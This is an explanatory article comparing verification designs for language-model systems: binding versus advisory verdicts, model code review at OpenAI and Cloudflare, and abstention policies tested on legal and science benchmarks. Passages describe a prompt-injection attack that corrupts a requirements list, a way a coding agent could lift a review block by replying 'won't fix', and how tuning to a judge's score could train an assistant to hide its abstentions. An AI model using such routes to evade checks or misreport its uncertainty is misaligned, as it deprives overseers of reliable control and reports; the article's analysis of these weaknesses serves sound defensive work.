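return NoAnswer("rejected", verdict.reasons)
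```

Now only drafts the verifier has approved can leave the loop. `NoAnswer` is a separate type from `Answer` and doesn't contain the draft, so the calling program can't display a rejected draft by mistake. `NoAnswer` also records whether the verifier rejected the work or never gave a usable verdict. An operator needs to know which happened, because a rejection may call for a better primary model, while a missing verdict may mean the verifier needs repair. If the task involves an action, the program should perform it only after receiving an `Answer`.

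The correction is worth making only if returning nothing is better than returning a rejected draft. For the story writer it probably isn't, so a developer could reasonably return the draft with the critic's last objection attached.

### Binding verdicts in VReAct

Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, make the binding verdict part of their definition of verification. They start from ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools until it decides that it has finished. To this they add verifiers that must meet four conditions:

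- The verdict comes from a component other than the one that produced the work.
- The controller enforces the verdict and does not pass it to the model as advice.
- Each verifier checks one level of the work, such as a single step or the final answer, so a rejection shows which level to redo.
- Each level allows a fixed number of rejections, after which the system abstains and names the level that failed.

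The pilot used five questions, each requiring the agent to link four facts found among 20 paragraphs. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, filled every role. In 20 runs without verification, half of which included a separate planning step, the agent never produced an answer. When limited to 12 steps, it always used all 12; otherwise, it called the same tool repeatedly until the provider cut it off.

With checks written in ordinary code and no planning step, the agent answered correctly in 8 of 10 runs and abstained in the other two. The runs were two passes through the same five questions with identical results, so the agent answered four of the five questions correctly. With planning added, it answered correctly in only one of 10 runs. In one plan, each step returned a plausible result of the right type, but the second step found the wrong navigator and the later steps built on that mistake. Afoud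 and Wu had designed a verifier to check how the steps fit together, but they left it out of the pilot.

The code checks made 24 rejections, eight of which led to a different answer that then passed. Model judges rejected answers three times, and one of those rejections led to a different answer that passed. The judge that reviewed plans rejected all five, usually because a plan did not guarantee that a search would return the right person, which no plan could do. Under a strict veto, the agent would never have started work, but the controller fell back to attempting the question without a plan.

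These results don't show that verdicts have to be binding, because Afoud and Wu didn't test a version in which the same checks were only advice the agent could ignore. The versions with checks also refused to repeat an identical tool call, and the researchers acknowledge that this alone might have prevented the endless loops. No agent gave a confident wrong answer, so the verifiers had none to catch. The pilot does show that an agent with a rule for giving up can stop and state the reason, which the unverified agents never did.

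*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a binding check under attack in a larger experiment. One agent reads a request and lists its requirements, others propose settings, and a last agent combines the proposals into a decision. Code signs the list so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, then tests the decision against it. If the decision fails, the system repairs it once, and if it fails again the system abstains. With the small model Qwen3-8B, this design reduced unsafe decisions under attack from 69.4 to 9.0 per cent. The code caught 78.7 per cent of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model checking the same decisions caught 59.0 per cent.

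The signatures contributed to that reduction, so it doesn't measure the effect of the veto alone. The check also depends on the quality of the list of requirements. When the attackers added one line of text before the first agent wrote the list, unsafe decisions rose from 14.6 to 37.5 per cent with Qwen3-8B and from 16.7 to 97.2 per cent with gemma-4-12b. The controller was enforcing a corrupted list in every one of those cases.

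### The strictest verdict wins

With several verifiers, the controller also needs a rule for disagreements among them. In a pattern that Handschuh and colleagues call the Fail-Safe Union, the developer ranks the possible outcomes by caution, and the controller follows the most cautious verdict from any source. For payments, the ranking from least to most cautious might be release, hold, block. A missing or unreadable verdict counts as "hold".

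In their example, a payment of 8,400 francs carries the note "Urgent: transfer today, the CEO approved it by phone, do not call back". Rules written in code hold the payment because it exceeds a limit of 5,000 francs. A language model might hold it as well, but the payment would wait even if the model's output were "release". A second payment, of 1,200 francs for catering, passes the rules. It goes out only if the model also releases it, so it waits if the model is down.

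The Fail-Safe Union extends a rule from access control to language models. In access control, several policies may apply to one request. One policy might let all accountants open the payroll, while another bars anyone using a public network. Under the "deny overrides" rule, which Handschuh and colleagues trace to a 2013 standard from the industry body OASIS, any applicable denial outweighs every permission, so an accountant on a café's public network can't open the payroll. The Fail-Safe Union also treats a model's silence as a reason for caution, so adding another source can make the outcome stricter but never looser.

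An invoice-paying agent from the hackathon shows the possible benefit of holding an invoice when either the model or the code checks reject it. Of 500 synthetic invoices, 300 should not have been paid. A small model alone paid 178 of those, code checks alone let through 89, and the two combined paid none. The combination held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the entrants' files and did not rerun the test.

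An earlier blind test is probably a better guide, because the entrants added further checks after it. In that test, the model paid 337 of 600 bad invoices and the code let through 174. Rejecting an invoice if either one rejected it let through only 29. If the two had made their mistakes independently, about 98 would have passed both. The overlap was presumably smaller because the code checks amounts and accounts while the model checks wording. Panels of similar language models, by contrast, tend to share their errors.

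Each extra source also adds false alarms, so the pattern suits cases where a hold leads to a second look and does little harm. Handschuh and colleagues advise against it where the cautious outcome is harmful, as when a system withholds an emergency call. They also describe a variant for outages, in which the rules alone decide while the model is unavailable and the program records its absence.

Code that changes a verdict before it reaches the rules for combining verdicts can defeat those rules. Handschuh and colleagues call this a Silent Rule Override, and they found an example in a comparison system built for the hackathon. If the judge answered "yes" but the text looked vague, a function changed the verdict to "no", which was harmless because it only made the outcome stricter. But the function also changed "unclear" to either "yes" or "no", and it recorded "yes" when it couldn't reach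 the judge. The rules received only the altered verdict, and the only trace of the change was a note in the field for reasons. Handschuh and colleagues recommend writing any such correction as a separate rule, so that it appears in the record of how the system reached its decision.

### Keeping an abstention intact

A system can correctly decide to abstain, but the language model that writes the reply may not convey that decision. *F-DACE* (Dey, 2026) addresses this problem in an assistant for retailers. When a manager asks, for example, whether a markdown would raise sales, statistical tools estimate the effect in several ways and return the numbers with a status of recommend, do not recommend, or abstain. GPT-4o-mini then writes the answer, and could easily turn a doubtful estimate into confident advice.

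GPT-4o-mini chooses the wording of the answer, and ordinary code compares it with the latest tool result before the manager sees it. If the tool abstained or failed and the answer doesn't mention this, the code replaces the answer with a refusal. This prevents the model from turning an abstention into a recommendation.

In a test of 24 questions, the tools abstained or failed on eight, and all eight final answers preserved that status. Dey doesn't report how many of those answers the code had to replace. GPT-4o-mini's instructions also told it not to hide an abstention, and it may have complied every time. The code looks only at the latest result, so it might miss an abstention if the model then called a second tool successfully.

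The code can't help when the tools should have abstained but didn't. In Dey's simulations, 30 of the 31 false recommendations arose because all the statistical methods lacked the same hidden variable and so reached the same wrong conclusion.

Dey also had GPT-4o score the answers for relevance. On questions about which lever a manager should pull, the average was 0.438 out of 1 because the scoring instructions treated justified refusals as evasion. When Dey changed the instructions to accept them, the same answers scored 1.000. Tuning an assistant to raise the original score would train it to hide its abstentions.

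## Code review by models at OpenAI and Cloudflare

A developer who builds on one of these frameworks has to choose whether a rejection blocks anything. OpenAI and Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, chose differently for code review. At both companies, a model reviews finished code before it enters the shared codebase, whether the author is a person, a coding agent, or a person working with one. OpenAI's general reviewer leaves comments that the author may ignore, whereas Cloudflare's reviewer can block the code.

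### OpenAI's advisory reviewer

A developer proposes a change as a pull request, and colleagues normally review it before anyone merges it into the codebase. OpenAI trained its reviewer as part of the models behind Codex, its coding agent, and trained it specifically to find critical flaws, according to *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025). The reviewer compares the stated purpose of a pull request with the actual changes, examines the code that depends on them, and runs the code and its tests.

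Most earlier attempts at automated review gave the model only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code. Training for review improved the results further.

Some faults depend on knowledge that the reviewer might not find. In *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, Srikanth (2026) gives the example of a one-line change that renames an experimental notification. The code still compiles, but another part of Codex listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. A team can put a rule about this in a file in the repository. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer found 98 per cent of the problems it was required to find when it had such rules, compared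 with 58.3 per cent in the baseline. The tests also included changes that broke no rule, but Srikanth gives no false-alarm rate for them.

Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision, which here means the share of comments that are right. They argue that engineers will bypass a slow or noisy check, however good it is technically. They want each comment to maximise:

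chance it is right × harm it prevents − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

The code's author has to check even correct comments, so a comment about a trivial fault can be worse than no comment. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a personal research notebook. On GitHub, Codex posts only findings with the two highest priorities, P0 and P1, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*.

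OpenAI makes the opposite tradeoff when it trains models to write code. The automated checks can be oversensitive, since no engineer has to read their false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues advise against using one verifier for both training and code review, partly because a model trained to pass an oversensitive check may write cautious, stilted code that frustrates users.

At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments, often with help from Codex. The rate was 46 per cent for pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53 per cent for those written by people. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, and over 80 per cent of the reactions to its comments were positive.

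The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, and Lu and colleagues found that verification helps least in this arrangement. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates for human and Codex code as a sign that oversight has not weakened much. That is weak evidence about shared blind spots, because a fault that the model misses both when writing and when reviewing draws no comment and affects neither rate. In a separate test, they reduced the reviewer's reasoning budget, and its recall fell faster on Codex's code than on people's. That test included only faults that an earlier reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed, so it could not detect faults that both reviewers miss.

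The general reviewer's verdict is advisory. Srikanth calls it "an additional reviewer" and leaves enforcement to tests, required approvals and branch protections, which are repository settings that block a merge until certain conditions are met. By contrast, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said on a podcast in September that an AI security scan covers every pull request at OpenAI and automatically blocks the merge if it flags a problem, according to a Chinese news report by 龙, *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*. The report doesn't give the number of merges blocked or the share that were blocked correctly.

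### The path of a merge request at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's first in-house AI reviewer put the changed lines into a single prompt. It made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the replacement, which handles each merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) in several steps.

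Ordinary code first removes files that aren't worth reviewing, such as automatically generated dependency lists, and classifies the merge request by size and risk. A change of at most ten lines usually gets one general reviewer and a coordinator. A change of more than 100 lines, or any change to security-sensitive files, gets up to seven specialists. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering standards, and the repository's instructions for coding agents.

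Each specialist has a list of what to report and what to leave out. The security reviewer, for example, should report faults that are "exploitable or concretely dangerous" and omit theoretical risks. Specialists label each finding as critical (it will cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it), a warning (a measurable regression or concrete risk) or a suggestion. The coordinator, which normally runs on a stronger model, then removes duplicates, drops findings it considers unreasonable, judges the severity of the rest and gives a single verdict.

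| What remains after the coordinator's pass | Verdict | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or trivial suggestions | Approved | The system approves the merge request |
| Suggestions, or some warnings with no risk to production | Approved with comments | The system approves the merge request |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Minor issues | The system withdraws any approval it gave earlier |
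| Any critical finding, or a risk to production | Significant concerns | The system requests changes and blocks the merge |

Only the last verdict explicitly blocks a merge. Withdrawing approval would also block it if the repository required the system's approval, but Cloudflare doesn't say whether any repository does. The rules favour approval, so a merge request with a single warning normally passes.

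Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests in 5,169 repositories. The average merge request went through 2.7 reviews, because the system reviews it again when the engineer pushes a fix. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19.

| Specialist | Critical | Warnings | Suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 6,460 | 29,974 | 38,464 |
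| Security | 484 | 5,685 | 5,816 |
| Documentation | 155 | 9,438 | 16,839 |
| The other four | 326 | 12,439 | 19,127 |
| All | 7,425 | 57,536 | 80,246 |

About 5 per cent of these findings were critical, 40 per cent were warnings and 55 per cent were suggestions. The three categories add up to 145,207, but Cloudflare gives a total of 159,103 and doesn't explain the difference. Cloudflare also says the security reviewer had the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4 per cent, although by its figures the proportion for code quality was 8.6 per cent. The number of separate faults is probably lower than either total, because the system has to repeat an unfixed finding at each new review.

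### The coordinator as a second precedence rule

The coordinator settles disagreements with the specialists before the author sees the review. If the security reviewer reports a critical fault and the coordinator classifies it as a false positive, the coordinator removes the finding, and the security reviewer can't respond. Downgrading the finding to a warning can have nearly the same effect, since a single warning doesn't block a merge.

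Unlike an extra source in the Fail-Safe Union, the coordinator can therefore make the outcome less strict. Cloudflare has a good reason to allow this. Suppose each of the seven specialists wrongly reported a critical fault in 2 per cent of good merge requests, independently of the others. If any specialist could block a merge, the system would stop about 13 per cent of good merge requests. A coordinator that recognised three quarters of those false alarms would cut this to about 3 per cent. However, it may also dismiss some real faults. Cloudflare's description of its job doesn't include looking for faults that the specialists missed, so it can lower recall but is unlikely to raise it.

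The coordinator can read the source code to verify a finding when it is unsure, but this doesn't catch mistakes it is confident about. Cloudflare doesn't report how many findings the coordinator drops or downgrades, or how many of those were real. It is also unclear whether the published counts come from before or after this filter. Engineers could estimate the coordinator's error rate by judging a random sample of the findings it dropped.

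The coordinator may also have to decide without every specialist's review. Each specialist has five minutes (ten for code quality), and after 25 minutes the system aborts any that are still running. Cloudflare describes in detail how it retries failed reviews with other models, but not what happens if those models fail too. If the coordinator can approve a merge request whose security review never finished, the system fails open.

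### How people override a block

A human reviewer can force an approval by writing "break glass" in a comment, whatever the models found. Engineers did this 288 times in the first month, in 0.6 per cent of merge requests. Cloudflare is proudest of this metric, but it is hard to interpret because most merge requests had no block to override.

The number of blocked merge requests would be a better denominator, but Cloudflare doesn't publish it. If every critical finding had blocked a different merge request, the 288 overrides would be about 4 per cent of the blocks. If each blocked merge request had five critical findings, the figure would be 19 per cent. Some overrides were probably not disagreements, because the system looks for the override comment before it starts a review, so that an urgent fix can go out even when a model provider is down.

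Developers also have an easier way around a finding. If a developer replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged", the system treats the finding as resolved at the next review. If the reply is "I disagree", the coordinator reads the justification and either closes the discussion or argues back. Cloudflare mentions no exception for critical findings, and it doesn't count these replies. If there is no exception, developers can lift a block on their own code by replying "won't fix", which makes the verdict advisory to them in practice. A coding agent with permission to comment could presumably do the same.

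The 0.6 per cent therefore shows that engineers rarely used the emergency override, and it may be low partly because they seldom needed it.

### Whether a noisy reviewer can keep its power to block

Both companies worry that engineers will stop using or heeding a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. The risk is greater if the reviewer can block changes, because a false alarm then delays the author as well as taking time to read. For example, a hypothetical reviewer that catches 80 per cent of serious faults, but that half of all teams switch off, would catch 40 per cent overall if faults were spread evenly across the teams. A reviewer that catches 60 per cent and stays on everywhere would catch more.

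Neither company has varied the number of false alarms and recorded who switches the reviewer off. Cloudflare did find that engineers often cancelled a review just because the model had thought for a long time without printing anything, which led them to assume that the job had frozen. The problem almost entirely went away when Cloudflare printed a message every 30 seconds that the model was still thinking.

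Coding agents can have the opposite problem, in that they may keep rewriting good code to satisfy a noisy reviewer rather than switch it off out of annoyance. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose agents write all the code and revise each pull request until the agents reviewing it are satisfied. In a Latent Space interview, *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo recalled that the author agent was at first "willing to be bullied" by the reviewer, so some changes never converged. The team then told the reviewers to favour merging and leave out minor points, and let the author agent postpone or reject comments.

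The usual response to concerns about noise is to block merges only for severe findings and post the rest as comments. False alarms about style then do little harm, and the reviewer needs high precision only for findings that can block. Cloudflare's verdicts follow this approach, as does OpenAI's combination of an advisory general reviewer and a binding security scan. The approach depends on judging severity correctly, because if the coordinator labels an exploitable fault as a warning, the faulty code can be merged with a comment attached.

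Cloudflare also restricts when its reviewer can block a merge request for violating an engineering standard. Reimann explains in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that each standard contains recommendations, marked SHOULD, and requirements, marked MUST. After engineers approve a standard, the reviewer can report violations but can't block the merge. A violated MUST can block it only after the company promotes the standard to "enforced". Teams see how the reviewer applies a rule before that rule can stop their work, and a rule that produces many false alarms can stay advisory.

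By August, when InfoQ (2026) covered the figures, the reviewer had flagged almost 230,000 violations of the standards and withheld approval over nearly 16,000 of them (7 per cent). Reimann calls these 16,000 blocked merges in the introduction, but later explains that the reviewer either withholds approval or blocks the merge, depending on severity. Probably fewer than 16,000 merges were therefore blocked outright.

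The two companies' rules also reflect how much harm a mistake would do. Lopopolo's team was building an internal test product and kept few blocking checks because, at its pace, mistakes were easy to correct and waiting held up a lot of work. Lopopolo adds that keeping so few checks would be irresponsible for a team producing less code. Cloudflare expanded its enforcement after two global outages in November and December 2025. In May, it argued that "rules without enforcement are suggestions" and that its new rules would have prevented both outages by rejecting the merge requests that led to them.

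That is plausible, but it assumes that the reviewer would have detected the faults and that nobody would have overridden it. One of the rules bans the command `.unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts. A linter, an ordinary program that checks code, can find that command without a language model. Cloudflare already supplies a linter for its TypeScript rules and is developing one for Rust, the language that uses `.unwrap()`. A linter gives the same result every time, so engineers have less reason to dispute it when it blocks their code.

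### Ignored findings that may have been right

Neither company reports how often the findings that people ignored or overrode were correct. OpenAI's figure of 52.7 per cent is the share of all comments that led to a change, whereas uptake is the share of correct comments that did. The two can differ because an author may change good code to satisfy a mistaken comment, or ignore a correct one. For example, if a tenth of the changes were responses to mistaken comments and a quarter of the ignored comments were correct, about 59 per cent of all comments would be correct, and authors would have ignored a fifth of those.

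Some ignored comments were probably right. In a talk about the project, Trębacz (2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*) described several times when a comment on Trębacz's own code looked wrong and proved correct only after an hour of investigation. An author in a hurry would have dismissed those comments. OpenAI also hired experienced engineers to grade comments, and Trębacz says even they found it hard to judge code they didn't maintain.

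Other companies measure reviewers in a similar way. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) defines its reviewer's precision as the share of suggestions that end up in the merged code. Pull requests on which the reviewer makes no suggestions get a perfect score. A reviewer could therefore raise its score by making no suggestions, or only ones that pull request authors readily accept.

Cloudflare says its system finds real bugs "with impressive accuracy" but publishes neither its precision nor its recall. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged pull requests later needed a bug fix. That measure is closer to the outcome that matters, but they give no number and no comparison with code the model didn't review.

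Cloudflare could find out how often its overrides were mistakes with fairly little work. The engineers who maintain the code could examine each of the 288 cases and check whether the code later needed a repair or caused an incident. Where someone wrote "break glass" before any review, Cloudflare could run the reviewer on the same code afterwards. At an hour per case, this would take one engineer about seven weeks.

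## Withholding the answer when the models disagree

When Cloudflare's reviewer blocks a merge request, the author can fix the code and try again, but a person who asks a question and gets no answer has to find one elsewhere. Because withholding an answer makes this extra work, a designer has to decide how likely an answer must be to be correct before the system gives it.

C. K. Chow published a rule for this in 1957, for machines that recognise printed characters. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, summarises it as declining whenever no option's probability reaches a threshold. The threshold depends on the costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs *k* times as much as declining, and a right answer costs nothing. If the best option is right with probability *p*, answering costs *k*(1 − *p*) on average and declining costs 1, so the machine should answer only when:

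*p* > 1 − 1/*k*

If a wrong answer is no worse than declining (*k* = 1), the machine should always answer. At *k* = 5, it should answer only if the answer is at least 80 per cent likely to be correct, and at *k* = 10, at least 90 per cent. The earlier condition for a veto compares the same two losses, but over a whole batch of outputs.

Chow's rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, and a language model's stated confidence often isn't. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to choose legal authorities and state its confidence. On questions where every authority offered was wrong and the model chose one anyway, its stated confidence averaged 91 per cent. Demir's main experiment therefore used a second model to decide when to withhold the first model's answer.

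### Choosing a legal authority

When a US court cites an earlier case, it often adds a short note in brackets saying what that case held. Each of the 5,314 test questions in CaseHOLD omits this note, and a model must pick the right holding from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none", and in 1,670 questions replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

Demir tested six ordinary language models and four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The company TypeSafe released the first decision model, Jev, in September. When the right holding was missing, the language models still picked a holding 38 to 86 per cent of the time, and the decision models did so 30 to 61 per cent of the time. In one such question, all six language models chose the option that replaced the right holding, while three of the four decision models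 answered "none".

Demir combined the two kinds of model in three ways:

- Under the veto, the system accepts the language model's answer unless the decision model's probability for "none" exceeds a threshold.
- Under the agreement gate, the system accepts an answer only if both models choose the same option, and sends every other question to a person.
- With the decision model first, the system accepts that model's answer if its top probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise calls the language model.

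The gate and the veto can each stop an answer that the other releases. Suppose the language model picks holding C and the veto's threshold for "none" is 35 per cent. If the decision model gives B 60 per cent, C 30 and "none" 10, the veto releases C, but the gate stops it because the decision model ranks B higher. If the decision model gives C 50 per cent and "none" 40, the veto stops C and the gate releases it. The third policy mainly saves money. When the decision model is confident, the language model doesn't run, so the two can't disagree. In all other cases, the language model decides.

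Each question ends in a correct outcome, a wrong citation or an unnecessary review. A review is unnecessary if the system flagged the question for a person although the right holding was available. Demir scores a policy as *k* times the number of wrong citations plus the number of unnecessary reviews, so a lower score is better. Demir tuned the thresholds on 30 per cent of the questions and measured the results on the rest.

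Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of the six language models, gave a wrong citation on 18.4 per cent of questions and caused an unnecessary review on 3.0 per cent. With Perplexity's pplx-decider as the gate, wrong citations fell to 9.4 per cent and unnecessary reviews rose to 12.7 per cent. The share of correct outcomes hardly changed, going from 78.5 to 78.0 per cent, and the second model added about 1 per cent to the price. On its own, pplx-decider was worse than Gemini at detecting that the right holding was missing, but it was still a useful check because the two models often made different mistakes.

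| *k* | Gemini alone, score per 100 questions | Agreement gate, score per 100 questions | Demir's finding across all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 | A decision model alone is nearly as good as anything else |
| 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 | A combined policy is best for every pair |
| 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 | For most pairs, the best policy sends over half the questions to review and makes about 2 per cent wrong citations or fewer |

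At *k* = 1 the score is the share of questions without a correct outcome, and Gemini alone does slightly better than the gate. The gate overtakes it once a wrong citation counts about 1.1 times as much as a review. Demir's claim about decision models at *k* = 1 depends partly on price. Liquid AI's d1-ultra made about as many wrong citations as Gemini for a thirtieth of the cost, but its accuracy was 73.6 per cent, compared with Gemini's 78.4.

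The result at *k* = 10 is less encouraging than it looks. About 69 per cent of the questions had a right holding among the options, so a system that sent every question to a person would score 69 at any *k*. That is better than Gemini alone once *k* passes about 3.6, and better than the gate once *k* passes about 6. The best policies at *k* = 10 come close to withholding every answer. A system that sends more than half of all questions to unnecessary review can cite the right holding on fewer than 19 in 100.

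Chow's rule explains why the gate does badly at that point. At *k* = 10, the system should give an answer only if it is at least 90 per cent likely to be right, but by Demir's figures at most 86 per cent of the citations that passed the gate were right. The gate has no threshold to raise, but an operator can tighten the veto until it stops almost everything, so a strict veto probably wins at *k* = 10. Demir doesn't name the winning policy at either of the higher values of *k*, or give separate results for running the decision model first.

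Demir acknowledges that nobody has measured *k* for legal research, and it would differ between a first draft and an appeal brief. The results also depend on how often the right authority is missing, which Demir set at 31 per cent. If a law firm's search tool nearly always found the right case, the gate would stop fewer wrong citations and cause more unnecessary reviews. For a firm on a small budget, the more useful result may be that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash made wrong citations on 12.8 per cent of questions when gated by pplx-decider. That is fewer than Gemini alone, at about a ninth of the cost.

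### Requiring one, two or three approvals

With several checkers, the designer can also choose how many must approve an answer before the system releases it. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) give figures for each choice in *Theoria*. The Theoria system rewrites a solution as a series of small steps, each with a stated justification, and has model judges check every step. It then certifies the answer or declines to.

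Saldivar and Slivinski ran Theoria on 185 expert-level problems, 155 of which a solver with web search had answered correctly. Two other judges, Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex, scored each solution as a whole. Theoria certified 105 answers, so the researchers counted each judge's 105 highest-scoring answers as certified too.

| Certifications required | Precision | Coverage | Wrong answers released | Right answers withheld (approx.) |
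|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 100% | 30 | 0 |
| Any one | 89.3% | 75.7% | 15 | 30 |
| At least two | 93.6% | 58.9% | 7 | 53 |
| All three | 97.0% | 36.2% | 2 | 90 |

Precision is the share of released answers that are right, and coverage is the share of problems that get an answer. Stricter rules raise precision and lower coverage, and each step withholds more right answers for every wrong answer it stops. Requiring two certifications instead of one stops 8 more wrong answers and withholds 23 more right ones. Requiring all three stops another 5 wrong answers and withholds another 37 right ones.

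If the penalty for withholding a right answer is 1, releasing everything gives the lowest total penalty until the penalty for releasing a wrong answer reaches 2. Requiring one certification is then best up to a penalty of about 2.9, two up to about 7.4, and three above that. At Demir's three values of *k*, the best requirements would be no check, two certifications and three certifications. The boundaries are rough because they depend on a handful of wrong answers and the researchers combined the verdicts after the fact.

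About 90 of the 118 answers withheld under the strictest rule were correct, so a user who took a refusal as a sign that the solver had failed would usually be wrong.

The three checkers made fairly different errors. Of the 14 problems that Theoria or Opus wrongly certified, only 2 were certified by both. Saldivar and Slivinski attribute this to Theoria's step-by-step format. However, Theoria and Codex shared 4 errors out of 11, as many as Opus and Codex, which both judged whole solutions. The format may matter less than the choice of model.

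A single judge was much less cautious than a rule that withholds the answer when models disagree. Even when the researchers told Opus to abstain if it was uncertain, it certified 148 of the 185 answers, and 14 of those were wrong.

### A verifier that can answer "I don't know"

In the experiments so far, each model reached its verdict separately and a program compared them. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) built a system in which a verifier reads the primary model's answer and can replace it with "I don't know", but not with an answer of its own.

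In the simpler version, the verifier either approves or abstains. In the other, it can also request a revision, for up to three rounds. If the verifier still objects in the last round, the user gets "I don't know". Many framework loops would return the last draft instead.

The test had 2,079 questions about images, of which 553 were based on university exams and 1,526 on long documents. The researchers made about 45 per cent of them unanswerable, for example by masking part of a diagram, hiding pages or asking about a year that the document didn't cover. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

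| | Exams: answerable questions it got right | Exams: unanswerable questions it declined | Documents: answerable questions it got right | Documents: unanswerable questions it declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60.7% | 1.2% | 67.3% | 17.0% |
| Alone, with a severe warning against mistakes | 59.7% | 41.7% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Alone, told to assess the evidence first | 64.3% | 62.8% | 46.4% | 82.8% |
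| With a verifier, one pass | 38.2% | 82.9% | 46.2% | 85.2% |

On the exam questions, the published rates imply that the verifier cut wrong answers from about 368 to 79 and right answers from about 182 to 115. That is worthwhile if wrong answers do any real harm, but nearly half the questions had no answer, which favours a system that abstains a lot.

A prompt achieved much of this without a second model. The severe warning that the user would be "imprisoned and fined" for mistakes raised justified abstentions on the document questions to 71.2 per cent, with little loss of accuracy. Madhusudhan and colleagues also calculate a single correlation that rewards both right answers and justified abstentions. On that measure, Sonnet's best result was higher without a verifier than with one, both on exam questions (0.334 against 0.287) and on document questions (0.430 against 0.383). But the verifier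 raised GPT-5's figure on the exam questions from 0.197 to 0.278.

Extra rounds of revision didn't help overall. With GPT-5 on the document questions, they raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.8 to 60.1 per cent, but justified abstentions fell from 69.4 to 48.9 per cent. The verifier evidently approved more revised answers, both right and wrong. For Qwen 2.5, a smaller open model, adding a verifier reduced the correlation on exam questions to about zero, which is no better than abstaining at random.

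### Prover-Verifier Deliberation

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) let the verifier question the primary model before deciding whether to accept its answer. In their protocol, Prover-Verifier Deliberation, the primary model (the prover) answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five checkable claims. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer. If the verifier hasn't accepted after 12 turns, the attempt counts as a rejection.

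The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. For the remaining questions, it can either withhold an answer or choose one by majority vote over the prover's attempts. If it uses the vote, the verifier controls only whether the system marks the answer as reliable, not whether the user gets one.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier. The protocol marked 77 per cent of the answers as reliable, and 84.2 per cent of those were right, compared with 52.2 per cent of the others. When the verifier had to issue at least one challenge before accepting an answer, the protocol marked 65 per cent as reliable, and 89.9 per cent of those were right.

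Simpler methods did at least as well but used more model calls. Sampling Sonnet eight times and answering only when all eight samples agreed gave 91.5 per cent precision at 72 per cent coverage. This beat the stricter protocol on both measures but took eight calls per question instead of about six. A debate among three copies of Sonnet, answering only when all three agreed, gave 85.7 per cent precision at 95 per cent coverage. This beat the standard protocol on both measures but took nine calls instead of about three. Reflexion, in which a model criticises and revises its own work, reached 82.6 per cent precision at 93 per cent coverage.

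The protocol may be more useful when combined with sampling. The stricter version and the eight samples both indicated that the answer was reliable on 54 per cent of the questions, and 96.3 per cent of those answers were right. When only the samples indicated this, 77.1 per cent were right. As with Theoria and the whole-solution judges, each kind of check caught some of the other's errors.

The protocol failed with the same two models on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions. Only 15.2 per cent of the answers marked reliable were right, compared with about 22 per cent of the others. The published figures imply that the system would withhold 77 per cent of right answers and 67 per cent of wrong ones. The false rejection rate therefore exceeded the recall, so a veto based on these verdicts would be worse than withholding answers at random. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku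 challenged what it partly understood and accepted what it couldn't evaluate.

With a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as its verifier, the answers marked as reliable were again right more often than the rest (59.0 per cent against 31.0 per cent). Even so, about two in five of the answers the pair would release were wrong.

An operator would need an answer key, or at least a labelled sample, to measure this gap, because it is a difference in accuracy. Sedoc and colleagues, however, describe its loss as a warning that an operator could notice without knowing the right answers.

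### Judges that see a conflict and still pick a side

All of these designs assume that a verifier will use its power to withhold an answer. Xu tested whether judges do so when the evidence is mixed. The judges checked factual claims against evidence and could return "supports", "refutes", "not enough information" or "conflicting". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but indicated a possible problem for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A panel of three models returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 96 per cent.

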